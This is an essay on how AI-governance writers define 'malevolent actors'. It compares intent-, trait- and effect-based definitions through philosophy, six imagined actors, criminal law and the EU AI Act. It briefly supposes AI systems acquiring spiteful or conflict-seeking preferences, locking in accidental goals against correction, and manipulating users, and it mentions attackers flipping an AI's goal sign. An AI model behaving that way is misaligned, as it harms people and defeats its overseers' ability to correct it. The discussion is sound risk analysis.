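# Defining malevolence in AI governance: the wish to harm, harmful traits and harmful systems

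## The question, and six actors on whom to test the answers

AI governance means deciding who may build and use powerful AI systems, and under what rules. Part of it concerns malevolent actors, people or groups whose goals or traits make others fear their influence over AI. The usual worry is that a dictator, a terrorist group or a doomsday cult gains control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about who else counts as malevolent, partly because they define the word differently.

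In everyday English, as in the Latin it comes from, "malevolent" means wishing others ill, and some policy research stays close to that meaning. *The PPOu Framework*, by Goldstein and Sastry, offers a way to estimate how likely malicious use of AI is, and it starts from the concern that "bad actors could intentionally misuse" AI systems for harm. But in October 2023, two junior researchers published an essay on malevolent actors in AGI governance and explained in a footnote that by "malevolent" they meant someone with "preferences conducive to risk, not that they actually wish to do evil". The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the essay on its topic page *Risks from malevolent actors* under the name of Callum Hinchcliffe, who posted it.

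The two researchers had a practical reason, which was to find out which safeguards would keep AGI out of dangerous hands. They looked at cases where the AI does what its user intends and the result is still a catastrophe. (In misalignment, the more familiar worry, an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend.) In one of their scenarios, a doomsday cult hacks an AI laboratory, steals an AGI and destroys the world with it. In another, a government that fears losing a war gets parts of an AGI through espionage and bribery, then launches a desperate attack. The cult wants to kill everyone and the government wants to win the war, but that difference hardly matters to whoever designs the laboratory's security, because both will try to get in and both may cause a disaster if they succeed. The researchers therefore needed a word that covered both.

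Readers who see a government called "malevolent" still take it as an accusation, even if a footnote defines the word differently.

### How the term widened between 2020 and 2024

"Malevolence" entered this debate with a psychological meaning. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) began with Hitler, Mao and Stalin and asked which personality traits the three seemed to share. They settled on the "dark tetrad": narcissism (inflated self-importance), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), psychopathy (including callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). They chose these four traits because they looked relevant and psychologists had already studied them at length. This is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

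Everyone has dark traits to some degree. Plenty of people flatter their superiors or enjoy a politician's minor embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann deliberately reserved "malevolent" for people with clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits, such as those who would enjoy watching torture or would kill former friends to secure their power. They acknowledged that this definition leaves out much of the harm in the world, since many of the biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate.

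The EA Forum page, last edited in September 2022, has a looser wording, which adds "other socially harmful personality traits" to the narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic ones. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) drops the list and defines a malevolent actor as a human or human-like agent with traits particularly conducive to harm. Buhler's reasons, given in a longer essay that May, were that many of the people worth worrying about might have very low levels of the dark traits, and that in a race to build AGI an unbendable sense of pride or a "no pain, no gain" attitude could be as dangerous as psychopathy, at least under some assumptions. He also wrote "malevolent(-ish)", asked whether the behaviour decision-makers should watch for could be called malevolent at all, and invited suggestions for a better term.

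He also saw that a wider definition might undercut his own case. One of his main arguments for paying special attention to malevolent actors was that they seek power more than other people do, and the evidence for this came from studies of dark traits. If "malevolent" also includes proud and stubborn people, those studies no longer cover everyone the word describes, and someone has to show separately that these people also seek power more than others. He thought it fairly likely that they do, but he warned of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a person defends a modest claim and then carries on as if they had established a bolder one.

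A reply under his essay defended the older definition on two grounds. Spite, one of the traits he wanted to add, was already part of the 2020 idea, and most bad traits occur together, so probably few people are very spiteful but otherwise harmless. That answer works better for spite than for "no pain, no gain", an attitude that many kind people share.

The October 2023 essay responded to Buhler's call for a new definition and moved the test from traits to preferences. The change in meaning is easiest to measure here because both sides used nearly the same phrase. Buhler used "preferences conducive to existential catastrophe" to mean valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. He excluded a preference for paperclips, an allusion to a stock example in which an AI built to make paperclips destroys humanity as a side effect. Nine months later, the two researchers'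 "risk-conducive preferences" included an overly strong wish to win elections. They presented all this as initial thoughts. Each had spent about five days on the project, at around four hours a day, and they had read only one earlier piece in relation to it. It would be unfair to treat their footnote as settled doctrine, but it does raise a real question. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, why should it matter whether the person wanted one?

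The latest definition in this line returns to psychology but keeps some of the added breadth. *What is malevolence?* (Nguyen, Althaus and Harris, 2024) defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, others' well-being. Someone who disvalues another person's well-being counts that person's suffering as a gain, while someone who fails to value it gives the suffering no weight either way. The paper defines a "malevolent actor" by predicted behaviour rather than attitude, as a person with a "concerningly higher probability" of malevolent behaviour than other actors, where malevolent behaviour means harming others' well-being or failing to protect it. Read literally, this definition could also include a kind person who is likely to fail to protect others because they are incompetent.

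### Intent, traits, preferences and the catastrophes at stake

Comparing these definitions requires clear meanings for several terms. A person's intent is what they are trying to bring about and the means they have chosen. A trait is a stable tendency to feel and act in certain ways. It persists even when the person intends nothing, so a callous man is still callous while he sleeps.

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Suppose one general bombs a city because he believes that killing its inhabitants will force a surrender, and another bombs it because he hates them and wants them dead. Both intend the deaths, but only the second has a terminal preference for them. He would keep bombing after a surrender, when the first general would stop.

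These distinctions yield the main families of definition:

- Under an intent-based definition, an actor is malevolent if they want others harmed, as an end or as a chosen means.
- Under a trait-based definition, an actor is malevolent if they score high on stable traits such as callousness or sadism.
- A systemic definition looks to how harm regularly comes about. In its effect-based form, an actor is malevolent if their traits or preferences regularly lead to harm in the setting they act in, whatever they wish. In its structural form, the danger lies in institutions, incentives and competition, and no actor need be malevolent at all.

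These writers worry about existential risks and s-risks. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's future or permanently curtail it. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Althaus and Baumann describe a scenario that combines both, in which a Hitler or a Stalin has an AGI that obeys him and a technology that lets him live forever. His permanent rule would end any hope of a better future, and nobody could check his cruelty. The possibility of unchecked cruelty explains much of the interest in malevolence as a separate topic, because a careless developer might kill everyone by accident, but someone who wants people to suffer has a reason to keep them alive.

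### Three jobs for a definition

People use the word "malevolent" for at least three purposes: to predict who will cause harm, to decide whom to keep from power, and to assign blame. These judgments don't always go together. An airline that learns a pilot is losing his sight can predict an accident and will stop him flying, but nobody thinks he has done anything wrong.

Any feature that reliably goes with later harm can be used for prediction, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Nguyen, Althaus and Harris want people to be able to think that someone has, say, a 30% chance of having high levels of malevolent traits without treating this as a permanent verdict on the person's character. Such an estimate is useful to a researcher comparing risks, but may be much less useful to a board that must soon appoint a chief executive.

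Keeping people from power requires a yes-or-no judgment, based on a sign that others can see before the harm happens. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, suggests that institutions could require "non-malevolence" of anyone who wants to hold public office or control a powerful new technology. The definition would then help decide who is eligible, and its mistakes would affect real candidates. Althaus and Baumann favour better tests for this purpose, but accept that any imperfect test will label some harmless people as dangerous and miss some dangerous ones, and that a government could use a label like "psychopath" against its opponents.

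A definition can also miss the most dangerous people. Diao (2024) observes in *Reimagining malevolence* that current measures identify the most conspicuously harmful people, who may not be the most harmful. Many psychopathy scales give weight to impulsiveness, but a violent and impulsive man may well end up in prison, while a patient man with the same lack of conscience may do more damage over the years.

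Blame depends on what a person chose, knew and could have done otherwise. Nguyen, Althaus and Harris argue against demonising people with malevolent urges, who did not choose to have them. They also insist on removing such people from positions where they can do harm, and on predicting their behaviour realistically. These views are consistent only if "malevolent" in the first two jobs does not already mean "guilty". The stretched sense of 2023 must also leave out guilt, because it was meant to rank actors by danger and expressly set aside the question of evil. The word's history may make it hard to use without implying blame.

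### The six actors

Six imagined actors show where the definitions disagree. Each has real influence over an advanced AI system, but they differ in what they want, what they are like and how the harm comes about.

- The sadist leads a country and enjoys cruelty. He watches recordings of his prisoners' suffering for pleasure, and he would want them to suffer even if it gained him nothing.
- The indifferent executive runs an AI company and does not care who gets hurt. She would not go out of her way to injure anyone, but when her engineers warn her that a product will, she asks only what it might cost the firm.
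- The zealot is sure that he is saving the world and that those who stand in his way are evil. He takes no pleasure in violence and will use as much of it as the cause requires.
- The proud racer is a developer who cannot bear to come second. She hopes that her system will do people good, and she skips the last safety tests because a rival is weeks from release.
- The well-meaning leaker works at an AI laboratory and believes that no company should hold so much power. He publishes the weights of its best model, the numbers anyone needs in order to run it, and so hands a copy to people he would never have chosen to help.
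- The harmful organisation employs thousands of people, none of whom wishes anyone harm. Each of them meets the targets for their own small part of the work, and together they do a great deal of damage.

Most of these actors have models in the literature or in history. Althaus and Baumann recount that Hitler had the 1944 plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. They also cite Albert Speer's account that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. The zealot is completely certain, sees a sacred "us" against an evil "them", and is ready to use any means. In later work on fanatical ideologies, Althaus finds all three features in Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

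The proud racer comes from the remark about pride in the May 2023 essay, and the leaker comes from the essay with the footnote. The latter describes an employee who fears the concentration of power in corporate hands and leaks a model "without any malicious intent", yet it discusses him under malevolent actor scenarios because of who might obtain the model. Althaus and Baumann listed indifference among the causes of the world's problems other than malevolent intent, but Nguyen, Althaus and Harris later included failing to value others' well-being in the definition of malevolence.

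The organisation raises a different doubt, about whether to look for a malevolent person at all. In the comments on *What is malevolence?*, one reader argued that colonialism lasted as long as it benefited the dominant group, and that benevolence and malevolence had little to do with it. The reader expected the same in a world where AI systems use resources more efficiently than people do, with the pressure to take everything from people "acting above the level of individuals". A rival guess in the discussion, offered without much data, is that mass cruelty may begin with a few dark individuals whom others gradually join.

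## Malevolence as the wish to harm

An intent-based definition uses "malevolent" literally, to mean bearing ill will. In the strict sense, a person bears ill will towards others if they want them to be worse off and would still want this if they gained nothing else by it. A burglar who only wants a family's silver makes them poorer but doesn't bear them ill will in this sense. A neighbour who poisons the family's dog out of hatred does, because he wants them to grieve.

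The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer built much of his ethics on this difference. In his 1840 essay *On the Basis of Morality*, he traced human conduct to three motives, which he thought everyone has in some degree: egoism, the desire for one's own well-being; malice, the desire for another's misfortune; and compassion, the desire for another's well-being. *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2025) explains that, for Schopenhauer, an egoist may ruin someone's life for a trifling gain but treats the victim's pain as at most a means, whereas a malicious person seeks the pain itself and may do so even when it harms him too. Schopenhauer classed pride and hard-heartedness as vices of egoism, and envy, vengefulness and cruelty as vices of malice. On his scheme, a developer too proud to lose a race and an executive who doesn't care who gets hurt are both egoists, even if they kill many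 people.

Enjoying cruelty does not make a malicious person selfish, according to an argument Hassan adapts from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. Butler argued that nobody could enjoy helping a stranger without already caring how the stranger fares, so the pleasure can't be the original motive. Hassan applies this to cruelty with a variant of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a person in another room, who was really an actor. Suppose an egoist and a malicious man both press the switch. When they later learn that nobody felt any pain, only the malicious man is disappointed. Real sadists seem to react in the same way. *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that they care whether the other person is actually suffering, not just whether the person appears to be.

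Schopenhauer's account of malice makes it harder to distinguish from egoism. He believed that malicious people are in torment and hurt others to relieve it, which led the philosopher Julian Young to read malice, at least in Schopenhauer's main work, as a non-obvious kind of egoism. Hassan's solution is that a person's reason for being cruel can change. Someone may begin by lashing out, find that it soothes him, and do it again for relief, until he wants the other person's pain whether or not it helps. Schopenhauer never described this change in detail, but it is plausible, and it means that a person who now harms others only as a means may come to want their harm for its own sake.

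The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2001) distinguishes malice, which he calls a pure vice, from two vices of people who do harm without wanting it: callousness, a vice of indifference, and selfishness, a vice of disproportion. His underlying theory, which *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) restates from his book *Virtue, Vice, and Value*, starts from things that are good or bad in themselves, such as pleasure and pain. Virtue consists in loving the good things and hating the bad ones. A malicious person loves another's pain or, if he is envious, hates another's pleasure. An indifferent person has no feeling where he ought to have one, and a selfish person has the right feelings in the wrong strengths. Hurka doesn't count a mild preference for one's own good as a vice. In his example, a woman who cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's will take nine units for herself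 over ten for someone else, but she will give up seven so that someone else can have ten. He does think it is a vice to care far more about one's own mild pleasure than about the vastly greater pleasure of others.

Hurka also borrows Henry Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who takes a man to court out of personal malice. The prosecution may still be right, because it prevents further crimes. In a variation on the example, a prosecutor with no malice wants the man to suffer in prison because his suffering will deter others. Few people would call her malevolent, but she would meet a definition that also counts harm chosen as a means. This wider version of the intent-based definition therefore needs a limit, perhaps that the harm is out of proportion to the goal, or that a gentler way would have worked. Anyone applying the definition would then have to judge a person's goals as well as their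 wishes.

### Sadism, spite, vengefulness and callousness

Ill will takes several forms, which psychologists study under separate names. Callousness usually appears on the same lists.

| Trait | What the person wants | Example | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | To cause or watch suffering, which they enjoy | A guard comes in on his day off to watch a beating | 17% would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them |
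| Spite | To harm someone, at a cost to themselves | A man burns down the house he owns with his ex-wife so that she can't have her half | 21% would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two |
| Vengefulness | To pay back a wrong, real or imagined | A woman spends years ruining the surgeon whose mistake killed her father | 12% say they take revenge for a serious wrong |
| Callousness | Nothing in particular; other people's pain doesn't trouble them | A landlord leaves a sick tenant without heating all winter to save on the repair | 12% deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable |

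*What is malevolence?* reports these figures. The 2021 figure on revenge comes from a long-running German survey, and the others come from a questionnaire that more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered. Sadism, spite and vengefulness overlap, but each can occur without the others. For example, the man who burns the house may not enjoy his ex-wife's distress or think that she deserves it. An avenger may lose nothing by taking revenge, and she believes she is justified.

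The statement about hell mentions "some people", and many of the one in six who agreed with it may have had a particular enemy in mind, which would make their answer closer to vengefulness than to sadism. This would fit the view in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) that a general wish to do great harm to others, whatever they have done, is rare in humans, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is very common. The wish to punish isn't always aimed at deterrence. The paper cites a 2019 review which found that people taking revenge don't seem to think consciously about deterrence, and may retaliate in ways that make no sense as deterrence. This is awkward for a definition built on ill will, because most people recognise the most common form of ill will in themselves and often approve of it.

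The callous landlord has no wish to harm his tenant, and he wouldn't be sorry if the heating mended itself. A sadistic torturer doesn't simply lack kindness. She desires her victims' suffering, and that desire is bad in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) gives this as a standard objection to the view, held by some early philosophers, that evil is only an absence of good. Nguyen, Althaus and Harris define malevolence as disvaluing or failing to value others' well-being, which covers both the torturer's desire and the landlord's lack of concern, while an intent-based definition covers only the desire.

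### Whether evil requires malice

Philosophers have a similar dispute about the word "evil", in the narrow sense that covers only the worst wrongs. Some, such as John Kekes, think that calling an act evil implies that the person acted from malevolence. Claudia Card thinks that people can do evil from many motives, even good ones. Eve Garrard is closer to Kekes. She thinks that evil acts come from a particular kind of motivation, and that its vileness explains why people react to such acts with horror. Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" fits Card's view, since it describes bland officials who commit enormous crimes through obedience and a failure to imagine other people's point of view.

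Card's view of evil is compatible with Schopenhauer's view of malice. People use "evil" mostly to judge deeds, which can be monstrous whatever led to them, while "malevolent" describes a will. An official who arranges deportations with an untroubled mind has done evil, and saying that he secretly enjoyed it adds nothing to our understanding of him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when speakers disagree about whether "evil" implies a wicked motive, listeners may attribute a despicable psychology to someone whose accuser didn't mean to suggest one. An intent-based definition of "malevolent" avoids this kind of misunderstanding because it gives the word the meaning most listeners already assume.

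### Valuing harm in itself: the versions for AI

Writers on AI have made ill will more precise by treating it as a preference. The clearest case is Buhler's "X-risk-conducive preferences", which place value on harm or destruction itself. Buhler also describes weaker, "quasi" versions, which are somewhat malevolent but couldn't cause a long-term catastrophe by themselves. He lists ways they might still lead to one. An AI might extend a person's nasty but limited wishes to what it predicts the person would want after ideal reflection. It might misread those wishes and pursue something worse. Or, instead of trying to give an AI their own values, the person might attack someone else's system by flipping the sign of its goal, so that an AI built to increase welfare reduces it as far as it can. The attacker might only have wanted to hurt the laboratory. This last route works only if the original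 goal was to improve welfare on a large scale, and the reversal does more harm the better that goal was.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why intelligent agents might fight even though wars usually leave both sides worse off than some peaceful settlement would. One answer is that fighting doesn't leave some agents worse off by their own preferences. An agent with pure spite acts as though it aims to minimise what another agent values. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Clifton considers both unlikely and treats them as the extremes of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences", which his group also calls "conflict-seeking preferences".

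Milder spite can also do damage. Suppose two states, each with its own AGI, are dividing 100 units of some resource. If they fight, they destroy 40 units and each expects to end up with 30. If each cares only about its own share, both prefer any split between 30 and 70 to war. Now suppose each state values an outcome at its own share minus half of its rival's. A peaceful share of *x* is then worth *x* − ½(100 − *x*), and war is worth 30 − ½ × 30, or 15. A state prefers peace only if *x* is above about 43, so the range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks to between about 43 and 57. If each subtracts all of its rival's share, no split is better than war for both, and an even split is only as good as war. A narrower range makes it easier for a bluff or a misjudgment of the other side's strength to end in war.

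Clifton defines pure spite by an agent's behavior, whereas Macé and colleagues define spite by motivation. They call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Their definition covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to harm. It also covers some harm that involves no suffering, because people can fail to get what they want without being in pain.

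Two other terms come from work on catastrophic risk in general. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes "agential terror", where someone uses a dangerous technology to do harm on purpose, from "agential error", where someone does harm with it by mistake. An executive who has read the warnings and doesn't care doesn't fit easily into either category. Nick Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", from his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is the set of actors who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. Bostrom defines this group by what its members would do, and allows for various motives. A terrorist who believes that destruction will bring paradise could belong to it without bearing anyone ill will.

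### Why malevolence might be worse than recklessness

A reckless person with control of an AGI could already kill everyone, so it isn't obvious why someone who wants to harm people deserves separate attention. Schopenhauer thought malice morally worse than egoism, and Hassan defends him. Hassan compares two people who tell the same lie to stop a colleague's promotion, one for personal advantage and the other to make the colleague miserable. The malicious lie seems worse even though office malice is common, so cruelty doesn't seem to shock us only because extreme cruelty is rare. This is a judgment about blame, but a governance researcher needs to know whether malice is also more dangerous. In the longer essay of May 2023, Buhler argues that malice is more dangerous.

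He argues in part that an ill-intentioned actor may be far more willing to take catastrophic risks, and may actively try to increase them. Such a person will therefore look for gaps in safeguards. A careless developer comes across a gap by accident, and a warning that her system could cause a massacre gives her a reason to stop. The same warning is useful information to someone who wants a massacre. Schopenhauer observed that malice is compatible with reason and "only really becomes terrible in conjunction with it", because a clear-headed cruel person can plan for the long term. He also thought that lack of opportunity and fear of reprisal hold back a great deal of malice, so a clean record proves little about someone who has never had much power.

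This part of the case is sound, but it applies to more people than Buhler needs. A thief also looks for gaps, and so does a government that wants to win a war. Malicious people differ from both because nobody can satisfy them by offering a harmless route to the same goal. They may still respond to threats. Schopenhauer accepted that one can show a malicious man that hurting others will bring greater suffering on himself, though this won't make him less malicious.

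Buhler also argued that malevolent actors could cause outcomes worse than extinction. Work to stop them is therefore worthwhile even for people who doubt that humanity's expansion into space would be good, and who might otherwise put little effort into preventing extinction. However, he thought malevolent actors were much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than suffering on an astronomical scale. He also noted that an AI could develop a preference for conflict by accident, because such a preference is sometimes an advantage in strategic games, so the worst outcomes could come about without cruelty, even though cruelty makes them more likely.

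The weakest part of the argument concerns lock-in, which means fixing values so firmly that nobody can later change them. Buhler expected humble, altruistic people to keep an AGI open to correction. He thought careless people wouldn't bother to protect its goals from drifting, while malevolent people would be dangerously likely to lock theirs in. His historical examples include the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments meant to last for ever, and the Nazis' talk of a "Thousand-Year Reich". But Akhenaten seems to have wanted people to worship the right god, so his case is evidence about religious certainty rather than malevolence. Altruists who were equally certain might also lock in their values. Carelessness may not prevent lock-in either. Macé and colleagues expect AI systems to preserve their preferences, as agents generally do, so an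 AGI with an accidental goal might lock it in without its maker's help.

There is still good reason to think that a person who wants to cause harm is more dangerous than a careless person with equal power and opportunity. But if careless developers outnumber malevolent ones by a hundred to one, they may account for most of the expected harm.

### Would botched cruelty still be terrible?

Buhler gave another argument for keeping cruel people away from AGI, which applies even if nobody learns how to give an AI the values they intend. He doubted that a tyrant who failed at this would end up with something like the paperclip maker, which is deadly but not cruel. What is bad may be less complex and less fragile than what is good, so a small mistake in implementing cruel values might leave most of the horror intact, whereas a small mistake in implementing humanity's values could lose most of what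 makes a future good. He could imagine a failed copy of Hitler's values producing something much worse than Hitler would have agreed to.

This argument has some merit. A good future probably needs many things, such as freedom, friendship, variety and some contact with reality, and a world that lacked any one of them could be badly impoverished, whereas misery needs much less. If the tyrant wanted to torment his enemies for ten years and the AI torments everybody for a thousand, it has got both the victims and the duration wrong, and each mistake makes the outcome worse.

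Other mistakes would reduce the harm. A common worry about well-meant AI is that a system told to make people happy might learn to produce smiling faces and fill the world with pictures of them. By the same reasoning, a system told to make people suffer might fill the world with recordings of screams, which would hurt nobody. Sadists want the suffering to be real, so a system that copied their wishes faithfully would need to know which things can suffer, and a botched copy might get such a subtle idea wrong. Buhler's claim therefore holds for mistakes about who suffers, how much and for how long, provided the system still aims at creatures that can feel. It is much less convincing for the gross failures that many alignment researchers fear. Since nobody knows which kind of mistake is more likely, the argument gives some extra reason to keep cruel people away from AGI, but not a large one.

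### Objections to defining malevolence by ill will

According to a long-standing philosophical view, everyone who acts on purpose aims at something that seems good to them in some way. If so, nobody wants evil, and an intent-based definition of malevolence might seem to describe no one. Michael Stocker argued against this view in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), as did David Velleman in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). Velleman gave the example of Satan, who would be a much tamer figure if he were merely mistaken about what is good.

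The definition can hold even if Stocker and Velleman are wrong. The philosopher Jason Baehr, whom Hassan cites, distinguishes impersonal malevolence, which is opposition to the good as such, from personal malevolence, which is opposition to another person's well-being. Satan may need impersonal malevolence, but a prison torturer can be malevolent without it. He may believe that pleasure is good, that his own pleasure is especially good and that his victim deserves the torture, and still want the victim to suffer. He also doesn't need any opinion about good and evil. Hurka notes that a person can want knowledge out of curiosity, without thinking that knowledge is good. People can presumably want someone's pain just as unreflectively.

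The psychologist Roy Baumeister raised a more troublesome objection in his 1997 book *Evil*. He argued that most perpetrators act from greed, ambition, wounded pride or idealism, and that only a small minority enjoy cruelty. He used the term "myth of pure evil" for the idea that wicked outsiders hurt innocent victims for pleasure. Perpetrators seldom see themselves this way, and often think that they are responding to a provocation or that the victim is exaggerating.

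Much of this concerns how perpetrators see themselves rather than what they want. The woman who ruins the surgeon believes she is in the right, but she still wants to ruin him. *What is malevolence?* makes a related point about narcissists, who may sincerely believe that they alone can save the world and that they are therefore entitled to crush anyone who disagrees. Its example is Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually believed she was a deity called Mother God, but who broke down at least twice, once in front of her followers, and admitted she was an ordinary human being. Few people with malevolent traits think of themselves as evil, and the definition doesn't require them to.

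Baumeister's evidence is more damaging to the definition as a claim about how few wrongdoers act from ill will. *The greatest vice?* similarly argues that groups or nations committed most of history's ghastliest evils, that legal systems and social customs sustained others, and that the usual explanations of evil account for less than many people think. If greed, pride, idealism and habit cause most of the harm in the world, a definition based on ill will leaves out most of the people who do it. A defender can answer that AGI might change the proportions, because a single sadist in control of it could do more harm than millions of ordinary wrongdoers. That is possible, but it depends on how concentrated control of AGI becomes and who gets it, which we can't determine from past atrocities.

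Finding out what anyone wants is also difficult. Schopenhauer thought that people often mistake their own motives as well as other people's, and that we see nothing but faults in our enemies and nothing but merit in those we love. Hassan adds that people often disguise malice as justice, as when someone takes up a moral cause for the pleasure of destroying a rival. The psychological evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy, claimed that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others do. According to *What is malevolence?*, newer studies have found that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits, and that even those who score fairly high on them tend to rate the traits as more unlikeable than likeable. This insight gives them a reason to hide these traits, and intelligent people can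 easily cheat on a questionnaire.

The wish to harm is hard to detect, which makes the definition hard to use when a board has to decide on an appointment. This doesn't show that the definition is wrong, because a condition can be real before anyone has a reliable test for it. The best evidence is what people will give up in order to hurt someone. If an official wrecks a subordinate's career when he gains nothing and even loses an ally, his colleagues have some evidence that he wishes to harm. Lawyers also infer intent from conduct, under their own rules. But a calculating sadist will avoid such conduct until he no longer has to fear the consequences, and he is the person it is most important to identify. An official's opponents, who have their own reasons to think the worst of him, may also see malice where there is only rudeness.

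### Verdicts on the six actors

The sadist is malevolent on every version of the definition, because he wants his prisoners' suffering for its own sake.

The zealot is malevolent only if malevolence includes choosing harm as a means. He chooses violence because his cause seems to require it, and he would presumably accept his enemies' surrender instead, so Schopenhauer's narrower idea of malice doesn't apply to him, at least at first. Years of violence may change that, if Hassan is right that cruelty can become its own purpose. A zealot who comes to think that evil people ought to suffer already wants some harm for its own sake.

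The indifferent executive isn't malevolent, because the injuries are neither her goal nor her means of reaching it. She would make just as much money if the product hurt nobody. Her vice is indifference. This conclusion is the hardest to accept, because she knows her product will injure people, and with enough customers she could injure more of them than the sadist does.

The proud racer is not malevolent either. She wants her system to do people good, but she cares far too much about winning compared with the lives she is risking. On Hurka's account, this is a serious vice of a different kind.

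The well-meaning leaker wants to protect people from concentrated power, so he isn't malevolent either. He may still be to blame, because he could have considered who else would download the model. Hurka holds that a person who really cares about good and bad outcomes will take the trouble to find out about them.

None of the harmful organisation's employees wants anyone harmed, so nobody there is malevolent under the definition, even though the organisation continues to cause damage.

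## How law and AI policy use intent

Criminal courts regularly deal with people who caused serious harm without wanting to, so lawyers distinguish more states of mind than wishing harm and not wishing it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the best-known American set of these distinctions in 1962 in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The code has four levels of culpability, or blameworthy states of mind. Suppose a demolition foreman blows up a warehouse and kills a man who was sleeping inside.

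- He acted purposely if the death was his "conscious object", for instance because someone had paid him to kill the man.
- He acted knowingly if he had seen the man asleep, was practically certain that the blast would kill him, and went ahead because the job was late.
- He acted recklessly if he knew that homeless people often slept there and chose not to look. He then consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
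- He acted negligently if the danger never crossed his mind, although it should have.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the way a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so everyday carelessness doesn't qualify.

An actor who is malevolent in the intent-based sense acts purposely. The Code treats "intentionally" as another word for "purposely", and a killer's purpose is the same whether he acts from hatred, for money or for a cause. A conditional purpose usually still counts, so a kidnapper who means to kill his hostage unless the family pays has the purpose of killing. Legal purpose is therefore close to the wider version of the intent-based definition, which includes harm chosen as a means.

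But criminal law also punishes people who had no such purpose. When a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough under the Code. Its homicide provisions, which Open Casebook reprints, count a killing as murder if it is done purposely, knowingly, or recklessly with extreme indifference to human life. A jury could convict the foreman of murder for pressing the button when he could see the sleeping man, even if he only wanted to finish on time.

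### Malice without ill will

"Malice" also has a wider meaning in law than in everyday speech. In *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), the Court of Criminal Appeal in England had to decide what "maliciously" meant in a Victorian statute that covered poisoning. Cunningham had torn the gas meter off the pipes in the cellar of an empty house and taken eight shillings from it. He didn't turn off the gas, although there was a stop tap within two feet of the meter. The gas seeped through a wall into the house next door and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep.

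The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. The appeal judges agreed that Cunningham had acted wickedly in stealing the gas meter, but they quashed his conviction for endangering Mrs Wade because the jury hadn't considered whether he foresaw that the gas might harm someone. They held that he acted maliciously only if he intended that kind of harm, or foresaw that it might happen and carried on anyway. They also accepted that malice doesn't require "any ill will towards the person injured".

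The law can treat a person as malicious towards someone he never thought about, provided he foresaw the danger to somebody. The *Model Penal Code* was partly meant to get legislatures to stop using the word. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, terms such as "maliciously" had no fixed meaning. The word "malicious" causes the same problem in writing on AI, since a lawyer may take it to mean recklessness and most other readers will take it to mean spite.

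### The European ban: objective or effect

The first of the few practices that the European Union's AI Act bans outright is manipulation. The 2021 draft covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, which is a test of purpose. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add effects to the test. The final Article 5(1)(a) covers certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person".

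The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
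4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads "purposefully" in the second condition as covering techniques that people design to undermine free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. Although the word seems to require intent, on this reading the supplier doesn't have to intend any harm, and the ban can apply even if the system learned to manipulate from its training data without anyone wanting it to. For the third condition, the Commission calls intent "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition" of the ban, though "sufficient" is a little misleading because the other conditions still apply. Under Recital 29 of the Act's preamble, an intention to cause significant harm is also unnecessary.

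The European test doesn't make companies liable for every bad outcome. The recital allows for distortion caused by outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. The guidelines also exempt a company whose system manipulates people only incidentally, as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely harm. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, the test is closest to negligence, although it doesn't require a gross deviation and leads to fines rather than prison. The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly.

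The guidelines aren't binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court could give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does.

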